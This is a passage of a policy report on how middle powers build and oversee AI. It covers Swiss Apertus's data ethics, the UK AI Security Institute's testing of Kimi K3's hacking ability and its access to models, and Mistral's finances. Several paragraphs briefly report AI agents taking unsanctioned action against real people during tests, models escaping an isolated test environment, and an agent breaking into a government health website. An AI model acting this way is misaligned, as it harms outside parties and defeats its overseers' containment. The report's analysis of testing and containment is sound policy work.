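Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre that runs Alps. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Training the larger model took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations on up to 4,096 chips at a time. That is about three times as many as SK Telecom's A.X K1 needed, and a fifteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

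At release, Apertus was strongest in languages. On XCOPA, a multilingual test of everyday reasoning, the larger model beat every other model in the team's comparison. Apertus was much weaker in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, as these scores for the finished chat models show.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) | Knowledge of Switzerland |
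|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 73.0 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 44.3 | 69.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 67.8 | 95.4 | 70.0 |

OLMo 2 comes from an American non-profit institute that also publishes its training data. Meta and Alibaba publish only the weights of Llama and Qwen. Llama and Qwen both beat Apertus even on questions about Switzerland.

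Within weeks, some users were calling Apertus unusable, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the team trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion, and added image input and an optional reasoning mode (Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026)). Downloads have passed four million, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the user community, knows of only about 70 outside deployments. He says Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt and was never meant to compete with ChatGPT.

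### How the team selected its text

Many website owners use a file named robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. Compilers of public web text collections usually follow this file as it stood on the day of collection. A collection may therefore still contain articles from 2015 by a newspaper that blocked AI companies in 2024.

The Apertus team applied websites' refusals of AI crawling retroactively. It ranked sites by how much text they contributed, then checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the top million in English and the top million in other languages. If a site's file blocked any AI crawler on the team's list, such as OpenAI's, the team deleted the site's text from every year back to 2013. It treated sites without a robots.txt file as having agreed.

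The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy public web pages for analysis unless the owner has reserved its rights in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Switzerland is not an EU member, but the Apertus team wanted a model that people could lawfully use in the EU. Other countries are more permissive. Japan, for instance, lets developers train on copyrighted works without asking in most cases. A government can loosen its copyright law without spending much, but its developers must still follow European rules if they want customers in Europe.

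The team next removed some personal data, using software to replace email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. The software did not look for names, and the team did not run it on mathematics and code, where it raised too many false alarms. In nine languages, the team also deleted the 5 per cent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

To limit memorisation, the team changed the training itself. Normally a model learns to predict every token from the ones before it. With a method known as the Goldfish loss, training skips the correction for about one token in 50. If Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, training tries to reduce

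L = −(1 / ΣGᵢ) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the correct token xᵢ. The preceding 50 tokens determine whether to skip the next one, so a passage has the same gaps however often it appears. A model that starts to recite the passage will probably go wrong at one of them.

The team tested this by planting passages from old books in the training text up to 128 times. When later given the start of a passage, Apertus produced text no closer to the original than it did for books it had not seen. The method failed for 22 of 10,672 passages, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many copies of these works, and even a different line break moves the gaps, so the model can learn the whole text from the copies together.

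### What these choices cost

Excluding websites that had opted out of AI crawling removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the text in other languages. The main multilingual collection still had 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as each model was trained on in total, though the team used only the higher-quality part of it.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how leaving out the refusing sites affected performance. They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights, one on text that included those sites and one on text without them. The first averaged 42.5 per cent on ten general tests and the second 42.8, so there was no measurable loss. A model trained without 1,158 news publishers as well, whether or not they had refused, averaged 42.6. One reason for the small effect is that other sites republish much of the same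 text. Removing the refusing sites lowered the share of documents that shared a long passage with the New York Times by only about a quarter.

The same experiments found some losses in specialised areas. The model trained without the refused text did worse on facts from tables and lists and was easier to mislead with false claims. Performance on medical knowledge also fell, since large medical publishers are among those that refuse. The models were small, and more sites may refuse in future. The comparison also leaves out books and private archives that a rich company can license, so it can't measure how much they would add.

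The Goldfish method doesn't seem to have hurt performance. In a small trial, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with it did slightly better on most tests than one trained normally.

A stricter rule for post-training had a larger effect. The team dropped example conversations whose licences forbade commercial use or were unclear. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this lowered average performance by 5.8 per cent in a trial, though averaging all 13 published scores gives about 7 per cent. The whole decline comes from the two MMLU scores, one marked leniently and the other strictly. The other eleven scores, taken together, did not change. The strict score fell much further, so part of the decline may have come from answers in the wrong format. The finished 8-billion-weight model was also trained under the licence rule and scored 60.9 on MMLU, compared with 39.1 in the trial, although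 it had more pretraining.

### Which data a country can supply itself

General web text gives no country much of an advantage, because anyone can download it. Apertus relied on collections that the company Hugging Face and others had already cleaned.

A country can supply text in its national languages, but there may be very little of it. The Apertus team gathered about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss text, mostly court decisions, parliamentary records and Swiss websites. This was equivalent to less than 0.05 per cent of the model's training data, and the team left it out of pretraining to keep the model neutral. Switzerland's neighbours make German, French and Italian text plentiful, but text in Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers, is scarce. The team added some 46,000 Romansh examples in post-training, and Apertus translated all six written varieties of Romansh better than Llama 3.3 70B.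 A government can therefore greatly improve a model's handling of a neglected language with a small dataset, but that dataset will do little for the model's mathematics.

Specialist records are probably a country's best data asset, because hospitals, courts and factories hold material that web crawlers can't reach. *Apertus*, an article from the university USI in Lugano, describes a system that writes discharge records for Ticino's public hospitals on local servers. Training a model on such records would be harder, because the country would need a legal basis for it, and experts would have to remove identifying details and check the contents.

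Post-training needs tasks, human feedback and records of how people use the model. A country can pay mathematicians to write problems and citizens to rate answers. The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour and surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with it. But usage records come mainly from having many users, and Blick's *Apertus 2.0* notes that open models lack everyday feedback. The model's four million downloads don't provide it, because each copy runs on someone else's computer. Some customers choose Apertus for its privacy, which also keeps their conversations from its developers. Since September 2026, users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have been able to opt in to sharing anonymised chats with the researchers.

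The team used synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, for much of Apertus's post-training. Five Llama and Qwen models wrote sample answers to about 450,000 prompts. Another model, built on Llama, scored the answers to ordinary questions. For controversial questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored how well each answer followed the Swiss charter. So even this unusually open project depended on American and Chinese models. Using open-weight models avoided the terms of closed suppliers, which ban using their models to train competitors.

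Copying a stronger model's answers, like distillation in general, is a poor way to overtake that model. Mathematics and programming are a partial exception, because a model can learn from its own attempts if a computer checks them. This requires good problems and plenty of compute, but not a stronger model.

### A translation tool for Ticino

The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino needed to translate confidential documents without sending them to an outside service. Artificialy, a local company, adapted the smaller Apertus model for this, using translation datasets, examples from human translators and human feedback. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the company's test results.

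| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before adaptation | 90 |
| Llama Scout | 91.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 92 |
| Apertus 8B, after adaptation | 94 |

In the technical report, the pretrained Llama Scout scored 14 points higher than Apertus 8B on MMLU, but in translation it was only 1.4 points ahead, even before the adaptation. General ability seems to matter little for translation. A small model is also cheaper to run in the canton's own data centre. About 100 employees were to test the tool first.

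The comparison doesn't show that Apertus was the best choice. Artificialy ran the test itself, EPFL doesn't explain what the percentages measure, and Apertus is the only model shown in an adapted version. Llama might have improved just as much if adapted. Llama could also have run in the same building, so confidentiality alone did not require a Swiss model.

Rudi Belotti, an official at the canton's computer centre, also mentions ethics, saying that the training data were not copyright-protected and that their owners had released them for AI. This is an overstatement, because Apertus's developers left out sites that refused, but most of the remaining pages are presumably still under copyright, and their owners had merely not objected. Apertus's data are still better documented than those of the canton's previous model, from France's Mistral.

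### Is data what holds Apertus back?

Apertus trails Llama and Qwen models of about the same size, so model size can't explain the gap. Meta also used about 15 trillion tokens, so the amount of text can't explain the gap with Llama. Comparing the two sizes of Apertus suggests that poorer text doesn't explain it either. The table gives average scores on seven tests of factual knowledge, before any post-training.

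| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (8B and 70B) | 56.9 | 58.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 53.2 | 66.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) | 58.6 | 72.5 | 13.9 |

The smaller Apertus outscored the smaller Llama, partly because many of the questions were multilingual. The larger Apertus was trained on nearly the same text and had almost nine times as many weights as the smaller one, but it scored only 2 points higher, so something other than the text probably went wrong. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights. It peaked at one-eleventh of the smaller model's rate, and the team had no time to try other values at full scale. If they are right, the problem was a lack of know-how, which more text would not have solved.

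Larger models might need better text to benefit from their size. But the pretrained OLMo 2, which has fewer than half as many weights as Apertus 70B and was trained on published data, averaged 62.0 on the same tests. Its developers probably didn't remove older text from websites that later opted out of crawling, though experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest this would have made little difference.

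Post-training explains another part of the gap. On MMLU, Apertus was about 11 points behind Llama before post-training and 18 points behind afterwards, although the two comparisons used different test methods and Llama versions. At release, Apertus had also not gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but most of its rivals had. Lack of data is part of the problem here too, because this training requires a large stock of such problems as well as chips and engineers.

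Scale matters more when the comparison is with the frontier. A country that trained a model with a fifteenth of 10²⁶ operations could double its web text and still be far behind. General text is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck for a country like Switzerland, but feedback and good practice problems might be.

Apertus 2.0 is in training and due in 2027. It will be the largest model the team can train on Alps, with a focus on programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks. If it catches up with foreign models of its size without using text from the sites that refused permission, that will be evidence that the missing text was not what held Apertus back.

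## Safety infrastructure: the UK AI Security Institute

Apertus is too weak to be much use to a skilled hacker, so the Swiss team could publish its weights at little risk. A country whose model matched the best open-weight models could not assume that publishing its weights would be as safe. It would need people who can test the model for dangerous abilities, and secure computers to test it on. Britain has no frontier developer, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests other countries' models, often before release. For part of September 2026, American developers withheld new models from AISI.

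### What the institute does

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It tests whether leading models could help someone attack computer networks or make chemical or biological weapons, and whether the models' safeguards would prevent that. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

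NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in spring 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). That is a lot for a testing body, but less than a twentieth of what South Korea proposes to spend on its frontier programme.

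Other countries can copy some of this cheaply. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and each run costs little. One attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Specialists who can design realistic tests are harder to get, as is access to unreleased models.

### Access by agreement and access by law

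A tester can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one. But paying customers get the closed model with its safeguards on, so a refusal may hide what the model can do. Testers need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards off. AISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers that provide for testing before release.

Under these agreements, AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs point out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it considers a model more dangerous than the developer does. The MPs list the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop a release among ten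 gaps in British law.

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through outside experts it appoints. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that places a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer. However, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Testers without the power to fine developers may therefore get more access.

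A British right to test models would also have limited reach, since most leading developers are in the United States and China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would have little effect on a model that its developer offers only to American organisations. And if the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company would probably obey, as Anthropic did in June.

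### The Kimi K3 assessment

AISI carried out the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Beijing company Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning before the weights were due. Neither institute had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing them.

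The 41 Chrome flaws mentioned earlier come from ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. According to CAISI (2026), a model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. The last stage, running arbitrary code, lets an attacker take over the target.

AISI built the other test, the 32-step company network, and calls it The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers, and the whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

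| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage | – | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average steps on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American score of 76 per cent is an average for several unnamed models.

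Some of these differences are more certain than others. With ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and six successes with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These ranges overlap, so the bottom row alone can't establish a large gap. The second row is much stronger evidence, because a model with an even chance of success on each flaw would almost never fail on all 41.

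The institutes also placed each model on a single scale of hacking ability, using a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 400 points higher than the difficulty, its odds of success are ten to one, or about 91 per cent. For most models the institutes estimated *a* from many kinds of task, but for Kimi K3 they had only its ExploitBench results, so its position on the scale is much less certain. If Kimi K3 is unusually bad at attacking browsers, its score understates its general hacking ability.

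The American models ran without their outer safeguards, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. Kimi K3 completed one attack, so it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network once someone has given it a way in, but a well-defended target such as a bank would be much harder.

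AISI planned a fuller test once the weights were public. It had already compared two earlier Chinese models with closed ones on 70 short tasks and in simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the two Chinese models perform about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months before. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This lag is roughly how long a government has between learning that a closed model has a dangerous ability and facing attackers who have that ability without safeguards.

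Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the new model's offensive hacking ability (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). The assessment may have influenced that reduction, but so may the general alarm about AI hacking that autumn.

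### When a developer cannot judge its own model

A Korean company that caught up with Kimi K3 would have to decide whether to publish a model that can sometimes carry out a whole cyberattack. Without good tests, it might publish a dangerous model, which it could never take back, or lose users by needlessly withholding a harmless one. Motif, with fewer than 30 people, is unlikely to employ specialists in both hacking and biology. A single national institute could employ them and test every domestic developer's models.

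Large developers benefit from outside tests too. OpenAI rates each new model's cyberattack risk, and it rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating. OpenAI still chooses the rating, but a published result like this would make a lower one hard to defend.

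The tests can themselves do harm. In July 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen such events in ten runs. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers, without owning a frontier model. A country with a small budget could sensibly start with containment.

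### Keeping model weights secure

A country that wants to hold another developer's weights, or train a joint model for several countries, has to convince its partners that nobody will steal the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a site should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the site should stop |
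|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that developers would need help from national security agencies to do so. Developers have moved up the scale since then, but they publish few details. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its most capable models against criminals and other non-state groups. It did not claim that this protection would stop sophisticated state attackers, which would put the protection below level 4.

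One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave its systems. Answers to users are short text, whereas the weights of a large model take up a terabyte or more. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a terabyte, which gives security staff time to notice. But the Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution about any site's defences in 2026. A model escaped from an environment that OpenAI thought was sealed, so a state's hackers may be able to break into a site that seems secure.

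American companies already run closed models in data centres in many allied countries, so poor security doesn't rule out hosting altogether. But in most of these cases an American cloud company controls the building and the computers. Hosting is harder at a site that the middle power runs itself. A public supercomputer such as Alps serves researchers from many institutions, and its operators want access to be easy. Making it safe for a partner's frontier weights would probably mean closing off part of the machine, vetting the staff and turning many of those researchers away.

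### Checking a supplier's claims

When Washington and Anthropic disagreed about the weakness in Fable 5, an allied government without its own testers could only choose which side to believe. A government with testers and access to the model could have tried the technique that exposed the weakness on Fable 5 and on weaker models, as Anthropic later did, and told its hospitals and banks how serious the weakness was.

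Buyers of open-weight models also need this kind of help. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as the first open model of its size, but a ministry can't judge from that how easily someone could misuse it. The joint assessment found that the model's safeguards would not prevent an attack. A country can read that assessment without having its own institute, but it needs one when nobody has published a result or when it doubts that another government would publish everything it knows.

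### Whether testing skill earns access

Just after the suspension began, the British minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the government wanted to offer "technologies that no one else can do without" (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). AISI is an obvious candidate, because if American developers and officials need its tests, they have a reason to keep giving Britain access to their models. AISI's access during 2026 only partly supports this idea.

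| 2026 | Model | British access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI tested it |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Washington cut off all foreigners and reportedly refused Britain an exemption |
| Around the end of August | GPT-6 Astra | AISI tested it before release |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The White House reportedly told developers to wait for American tests |
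| 12 October | Latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | AISI was testing them |

In June the British government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption from the US ban on Anthropic's AI. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Some organisations, including the security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview (The Next Web, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). But parts of America's National Security Agency, which employs some of the world's best hackers, lost Mythos 5 (Defense One, 2026), so skill can't have determined who kept the model.

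But June was an emergency in which Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. September is a better test of why AISI loses access, because AISI was no less skilled when it was left out of testing Mythos 5.1 than when it tested GPT-6 Astra a few days earlier. Anthropic had never before excluded AISI from pre-release testing, and it gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American bodies (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The White House's reported request came three weeks later. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior American official defending the request because "they're American companies". Nationality therefore explains AISI's exclusion better than doubts about its work do.

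Diplomacy seems to have secured the UK's access to the latest AI models for safety testing. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this access and gave some of the credit to a summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. But he cautioned that countries that rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

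Skill may still have strengthened Britain's case. AISI received GPT-6 Astra before release, but the EU's agency ENISA got it only afterwards. In the week that AISI went without Mythos 5.1, ENISA received only the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The comparison is imperfect, because ENISA does a different job and developers may be warier of the EU. AISI also supplied one of the two tests in the Kimi K3 assessment, so American officials do benefit from the partnership. But they were willing to go without British tests in September, so AISI's work falls short of Baroness Lloyd's standard.

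In late 2025 Australia's government promised about A$30 million (roughly £15 million) for a smaller AI safety institute, less than a quarter of AISI's budget for a single year. In May 2026 the Australian institute agreed with AISI to collaborate on methods and share research findings. For a small institute, this may be more realistic than negotiating with every developer, and a few specialists using Inspect could test open-weight models without the developers' permission. But if Australia relied on AISI in this way, what it could learn about unreleased models would depend on the UK as well as the US.

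An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data website in June 2026, and Information Age reports that the government heard about it only in September. A legal duty to report incidents would have helped Australia more than greater skill would. Britain plans to introduce rules on reporting serious AI incidents through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

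### Whether testers help a country build

For now, good testers mostly don't help a country build a model. Britain has had AISI for three years and still has no frontier developer, and hiring another hundred testers would not bring South Korea's best model closer to Claude. Testing a finished model teaches people little about keeping thousands of chips working together, and AISI can't shorten the wait for electricity at Loughton.

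The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. AISI's specialists write difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and Apertus needed many more of these for its post-training. The same people could write problems for both testing and training, although the two sets would have to be different because a model does misleadingly well on a test it has trained on. A public institute also gives experienced researchers a reason to work in the country. For example, AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

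The objection also gets weaker as a country's models improve. Safety testing did little to limit what Switzerland could do with Apertus, but a country with a model as capable as Kimi K3 would need it before every release. AISI took years to hire its staff and build its test networks, so a government that waited until its model was ready would be too late. South Korea's planned frontier programme has no budget for safety testing, so its developers would have to pay for it themselves or rely on the small safety institute the country opened in 2024.

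## Money and joint action: Mistral and proposals for a shared frontier project

Test networks, grid connections and experienced engineers cost money, and developers in middle powers have far less of it than the leading American companies. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, has raised more than most. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion), which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes as the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. But that is only about what South Korea proposes to spend on its frontier programme, and it would pay for little more than a tenth of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt.

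### How Mistral pays for its models

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google's DeepMind, founded Mistral with two former Meta researchers. The company releases open-weight models and earns money by helping large organisations adapt and run them. Its customers include Airbus, BMW and HSBC. *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*, published in Mint, reports that the company expects its annual recurring revenue, meaning its current contracts scaled up to a full year, to pass $1 billion in 2026.

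Samsung led the September round, which valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, nearly double its valuation a year earlier. A lot of the company's money goes into data centres. Earlier in 2026 it borrowed $830 million for one near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

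In October Mistral introduced Large 4, its biggest model, which has about 1.05 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Those chips would need about 600 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations if they ran at a fifth of their rated speed, as assumed earlier for Loughton. They would need ten months even at twice that speed, so Large 4 is probably below the threshold. Mistral says, based on its own results, that the model comes close to the frontier in programming, cybersecurity and financial analysis.

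Mensch told Mint that customers want to be sure of getting better models a year from now, and that Mistral can only guarantee this by continuing to train its own. Revenue from those customers helps fund the training, and good contracts also persuade investors to pay for more chips. But one disappointing model can drive customers away and shrink the next funding round.

BCG estimated that in early 2026 Mistral's revenue, valuation and total capital raised were each about 2 per cent of OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) gives Mistral's valuation from its previous round as $14 billion, which at 2 per cent would put OpenAI's at roughly $700 billion. Mistral's valuation has since risen to about $24 billion, or about 3.5 per cent of that figure, but OpenAI's may have risen too. BCG put Mistral's models about 3 to 10 months behind the frontier. That is impressive for a company that has raised about a fiftieth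 as much money as OpenAI, though a follower can copy methods that others paid to discover.

### Whether Mistral lacks money or customers

Mistral does not appear to be short of investors, although Europe's capital markets are shallower than America's. By BCG's figures, its shares of the capital and the revenue are both about 2 per cent. If investors were unusually reluctant to back a European company, Mistral's share of the capital would be smaller than its share of the revenue. Mistral can also raise money abroad, and its backers include Samsung, Nvidia and several American funds. At the September valuation, investors were paying around 24 times its expected recurring revenue.

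Training a model doesn't cost less when a company has fewer customers, so a company with a fiftieth of OpenAI's revenue can't train an equally good model for a fiftieth of the price. Mistral is short of the money needed at the frontier mainly because it has too few customers, and a one-off government grant wouldn't change that.

Investment also helps create revenue. OpenAI raised billions of dollars before it had much revenue, and a similar bet on Mistral in 2023 might have given it a better model and, with it, more customers. But money isn't enough. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) points out that Elon Musk's company xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, and that Meta's AI lab is struggling despite the company's wealth.

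### Governments as customers, and a merger

Mensch hopes to sell more to European governments that worry about relying on American and Chinese suppliers. A contract has some advantages over a grant, since it can be renewed every year and civil servants who use a model daily produce the kind of feedback that Apertus lacks. But even if governments doubled Mistral's revenue, the extra $1 billion would not pay for one leading training run in 2027, which Abecassis and colleagues project will cost $2.8 billion.

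Procurement also burdens the people who have to use the product. Leicht complains that French civil servants spend the first minutes of meetings failing to log in to a domestic video tool before they switch to the phone. The damage could be much greater with AI, because a hospital or tax office with a weaker model would do worse work. He advises governments to give domestic developers limited support and never to force anyone to use their products. He sees some value in Mistral as a shared fallback for European countries if the United States cut them off. Governments could pay for that directly, much as they pay for a reserve power station, and let each agency choose its everyday model.

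Companies can also gain customers by merging. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, and BCG values the combination at $20 billion. The two companies can now train one family of models for both sets of customers instead of paying for two, but neither has a frontier model or anything close to a frontier budget. Even Mistral and the merged company together would be worth only about 6 per cent of OpenAI's early-2026 valuation.

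### Three plans for pooling

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* makes the economic argument for a joint project by comparing training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Ten countries can share the cost of writing one book, and each can then print as many copies as it needs.

Abecassis and colleagues set out a shared frontier project in a blueprint from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes a looser club led by the EU, and Leicht describes a much larger project.

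| | Abecassis and colleagues | European Council on Foreign Relations | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mid-sized economies with AI talent, data and chips; no fixed list | The EU and countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea | The EU, Canada and Australia first; Britain, Japan and South Korea invited |
| Contributions | Money, chips, data or staff, possibly with rights in proportion | Joint research, and paid access to each other's computing centres | Money paid on the first day with no refunds, plus staff and sites |
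| Governance | Appointed managers, overseen by member states | None proposed | A company-like laboratory, with one representative per country |
| Schedule | No dates, but a call to act quickly | None | Four years |
| Cost | $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026, $6.6 billion in 2028 | No total | About $500 billion |

The plans also differ on how to reach the frontier. The European Council on Foreign Relations wants members to look for alternatives to today's methods, for example in AI for robots. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a similar plan, the Frontier AI Initiative, backed by 30 leading researchers. According to the think tank CFG, it is meant to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind.

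Leicht would instead copy the American labs as closely as possible, because theirs is the only method known to work. He argues that the search for new methods also benefits from scale, and that the leading companies have repeatedly found new ones without losing their lead. The Oxford blueprint takes a middle position, proposing many small experiments and a few large training runs. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral as proof that clever design can replace some spending, but concedes that both fell short of the frontier. New methods therefore seem useful for cutting a joint project's costs, but risky to rely on.

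### What the prices include

The Oxford figures are extrapolated from what xAI spent in 2025 on one model and one cluster, on the assumption that past growth continues. The training figure covers electricity and a share of the hardware but not salaries. The blueprint projects the price of a leading cluster at $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Adding the training figures to the cluster prices would count some of the hardware twice.

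These are prices for single purchases, and a frontier developer also has to pay for failed experiments and several training runs a year. The starting points are uncertain too. The blueprint notes that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times its own figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the typical cluster at about ten times the cost of the training run, compared with about three times in the Oxford projection for 2028. At a ratio of ten, the 2028 cluster would cost $66 billion.

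Leicht told the podcast 80,000 Hours that his $500 billion figure was based on educated guesses, including a need for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. That is nearly 800 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. The EU's five planned "Gigafactories", on which the Oxford blueprint partly relies, would have a little over 500,000 chips in total.

Figures from the electricity cases allow a rough check of the total. At Loughton's initial ratio of power to chips, 3 million chips would need about 6.5 gigawatts.

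| Item | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $30 billion to $53 billion per gigawatt | $195 billion to $345 billion |
| Electricity | 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, at full power throughout | $23 billion |
| Staff | 1,000 people at $5 million a year each | $20 billion |
| Total | | About $240 billion to $390 billion |

This leaves between $110 billion and $260 billion of Leicht's total. The project could easily spend that, because it would have to outbid other buyers for scarce chips and replace some of its chips within the four years. So $500 billion looks like the right order of magnitude for a project of that size. But tariffs or other American retaliation would add to the cost, as would running the model for hundreds of millions of people.

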